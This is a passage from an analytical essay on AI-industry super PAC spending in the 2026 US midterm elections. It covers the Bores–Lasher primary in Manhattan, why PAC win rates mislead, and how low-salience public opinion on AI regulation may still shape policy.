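Sledge calculates from official records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it, or 42%, for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York state assembly and a sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan.

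Other reports give higher totals because they count more groups. City & State (2026) puts spending against Bores at about $8 million and spending for him at about $18 million, including money from a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. The difference between the two totals suggests that Larsen's group spent about $5 million.

Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. With 87% of ballots counted, Lasher had 40,106 votes (39.1%) and Bores had 35,822 (35%) (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). Leading the Future had opposed Bores, so it could have counted the result as a success.

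But voters who wanted AI regulated could have chosen either man. Axios reported that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, notes that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Because the two leading candidates differed so little on AI, the result is almost no evidence of whether voters in the district wanted AI regulation.

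Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, who wanted him as successor. Governor Kathy Hochul and much of the West Side's political establishment backed him, and Rogelberg reports that people expected him to win. *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) reports more than $39 million of outside spending in the race, including $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg for a super PAC that supported Lasher. Together with the $8 million spent against Bores, that comes to $18 million, about as much as Bores's supporters spent. Much of the advertising's effect, if it had any, may therefore have cancelled out.

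Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, drew the opposite lesson from the one Leading the Future probably drew. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the industry attacked him, and that the backlash had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be right, and Bores did build his coalition partly on a promise to be tough on AI companies. But he also became better known over a long campaign, and $18 million in support helped him. We can't separate a backlash against the attacks from the effect of the money the attacks brought him.

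### The retreat from close races

The networks changed how they spent after the primaries. Sledge found that by 29 October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and that the largest network was spending modestly and mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which opposes federal preemption, thinks the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. If so, they may have feared that voters would punish any candidate they helped.

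Ordinary caution about money could also lead a super PAC to spend early and in primaries, even if AI were popular. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of its effect on which candidate people chose was zero. Effects were easier to find in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

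A PAC may also care less about who wins than about what the winners do. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work for Google, told Rogelberg that these PACs are partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future is signaling that it will target anyone who leads a push for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First is signaling that it will support them. A group with that aim gains little from a close race in which the candidates hardly mention AI, and donations in safe seats buy goodwill from people who are certain to be in Congress.

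Curi found that the networks' advertisements largely avoided AI, which fits both Claypool's explanation and the idea that few voters care enough about AI to base their vote on it.

### Why a winning record proves little

Kovacevich also pointed out that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. Suppose a PAC backs 30 candidates, of whom 24 have a 95% chance of winning and 6 have a 50% chance. Without the PAC's help, we would expect about 26 of them to win (24 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.5 = 25.8), so the PAC could advertise a success rate of 86% even if it had no effect.

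Suppose a PAC's money raises its candidates' chance of winning each of six close races from 50% to 60%. The expected number of wins rises by only 0.6, too little to notice when luck alone can easily add or remove two. A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with a forecast made before the PAC announced its support. The test would be even better if the PAC chose at random which suitable candidates to help, but no PAC is likely to agree to that.

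Losses are just as hard to interpret, because groups often send money to candidates who are at risk of losing. Spending can therefore look harmful even when it helped.

It is easy to pick an election result that supports either view of whether standing up to the AI industry wins votes, as two Republican contests in Utah in June show. Doug Fiefia, who had refused to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure and campaigned against AI super PACs, won a seat in the state senate. Karianne Lisonbee made a huge proposed data centre a central issue against Representative Blake Moore, who had not directly opposed it, and she lost. But she may have lost simply because she was running against a sitting member of Congress.

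### How opinion can matter without changing votes

Politicians can respond to what voters might do later. The political scientist V. O. Key called this "latent opinion" in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961). Voters may pay no attention to an issue today, but a legislator has to guess how they would react if an opponent ran an ad about it.

Suppose 60% of voters in a senator's state oppose a bill to block state AI laws, and 4% of those who hear that she voted for it would switch to her opponent because of it. If only 5% of the voters who oppose the bill hear about her vote, she loses 0.12% of the electorate (0.6 × 0.05 × 0.04). If her opponent's campaign informs half of them, she loses 1.2%. Each switch takes a vote from her and gives one to her opponent, so the margin moves by 2.4 points. A senator who expects to win by 15 points can ignore this, but one in a close race might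 vote against the bill.

If she does, the opponent has nothing to advertise, and AI stays a minor issue in the election. An exit poll would show that hardly anyone voted on AI, even though she took her position because she feared that people would. A low figure such as Cygnal's 1% therefore doesn't rule out public opinion having a lot of influence on policy.

Some politicians seemed to expect trouble in 2026. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser on the panel that Mills reports, said that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public resistance but had not seen the governors' private polls. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the change evidently didn't decide either election.

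Low salience also helps organised interests. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually gets its way on issues that voters ignore, because politicians rely on lobbyists' expertise and face little pressure from anyone else. An AI company's staff will read every clause of a bill on safety tests, but most people who told pollsters they want such tests will never learn that the bill exists. The industry could therefore accept a popular law and lobby over its definitions and exemptions. Nick Penniman, whose organisation Issue One campaigns for political reform, suspects something like this. On the same panel, he said that some AI leaders were in effect asking for rules but not "too much".

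Congressional staff probably know that voters aren't paying attention to AI policy. In Punchbowl News' spring 2026 survey of senior staff, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% named AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 93% named inflation and the cost of living. That ranking roughly matches voters' own. Staff may be worse at judging which policies voters want. In a 2019 study, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that senior staff often misjudged their constituents' opinions, and that those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information were less accurate.

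Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared public opinion with law in American states on 39 policies, in areas such as abortion, education and health care. States were more likely to adopt a policy the more popular it was, but the law matched the majority's view only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that got more attention. If AI regulation follows the same pattern, a 70% majority in favor makes a law more likely but far from certain.

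After senators rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in a separate, public vote, supporters of preemption turned to a defence bill and then to a presidential order. This suggests that politicians feared a backlash and that the industry's allies looked for less visible routes. However, leaders of both parties often attach stalled proposals to defence bills simply because those bills nearly always pass.

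### Competing accounts of the midterms

The AI newsletter Transformer called the election a "paradigm-shifting moment" for AI policy. Irwin and colleagues accept that people didn't vote on AI alone, but think it was probably connected to the issues that did decide votes, including the economy, corruption and a sense that the government serves the wealthy. They expect Congress to seriously consider ideas it once dismissed, such as bans on new data centres.

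PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, based on the AP's survey, that most voters were exhausted and exasperated by Trump. This could explain the result without AI, and it fits what people said before the election. In Pew's July survey, 42% of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, and 22% as a vote for him.

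Gardner and a colleague at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, distinguish between AI's role in the campaign, its role on the ballot and in voters' decisions, and the result's effect on policy (*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, 2026). This distinction helps explain how Transformer and the AP could both be right. A change of majority can transform AI policy even if no one voted on AI, because the new majority will choose which bills reach the floor.

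Newsweek's panel disagreed about what should follow. Buchanan's firm had found AI at the bottom of the list of reasons, but when the same voters were asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies. Penniman wanted a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before release, and expected AI to drive future elections. Mamo, who had advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard less about particular AI policies than about a world changing too fast for people to control. Mamo also warned against treating the votes on data centres as a national mandate, because some places want the investment.

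Buchanan's two findings give the Democrats some freedom in choosing how to regulate AI. Voters who want a crackdown on AI companies but didn't vote for one are unlikely to have a particular bill in mind, so a disclosure rule might satisfy them as well as a strict licensing law would, until something goes wrong. Pollsters could start testing this now by asking a panel of voters what they expect Congress to do about AI, then asking the same people in 2028 whether Congress did it.
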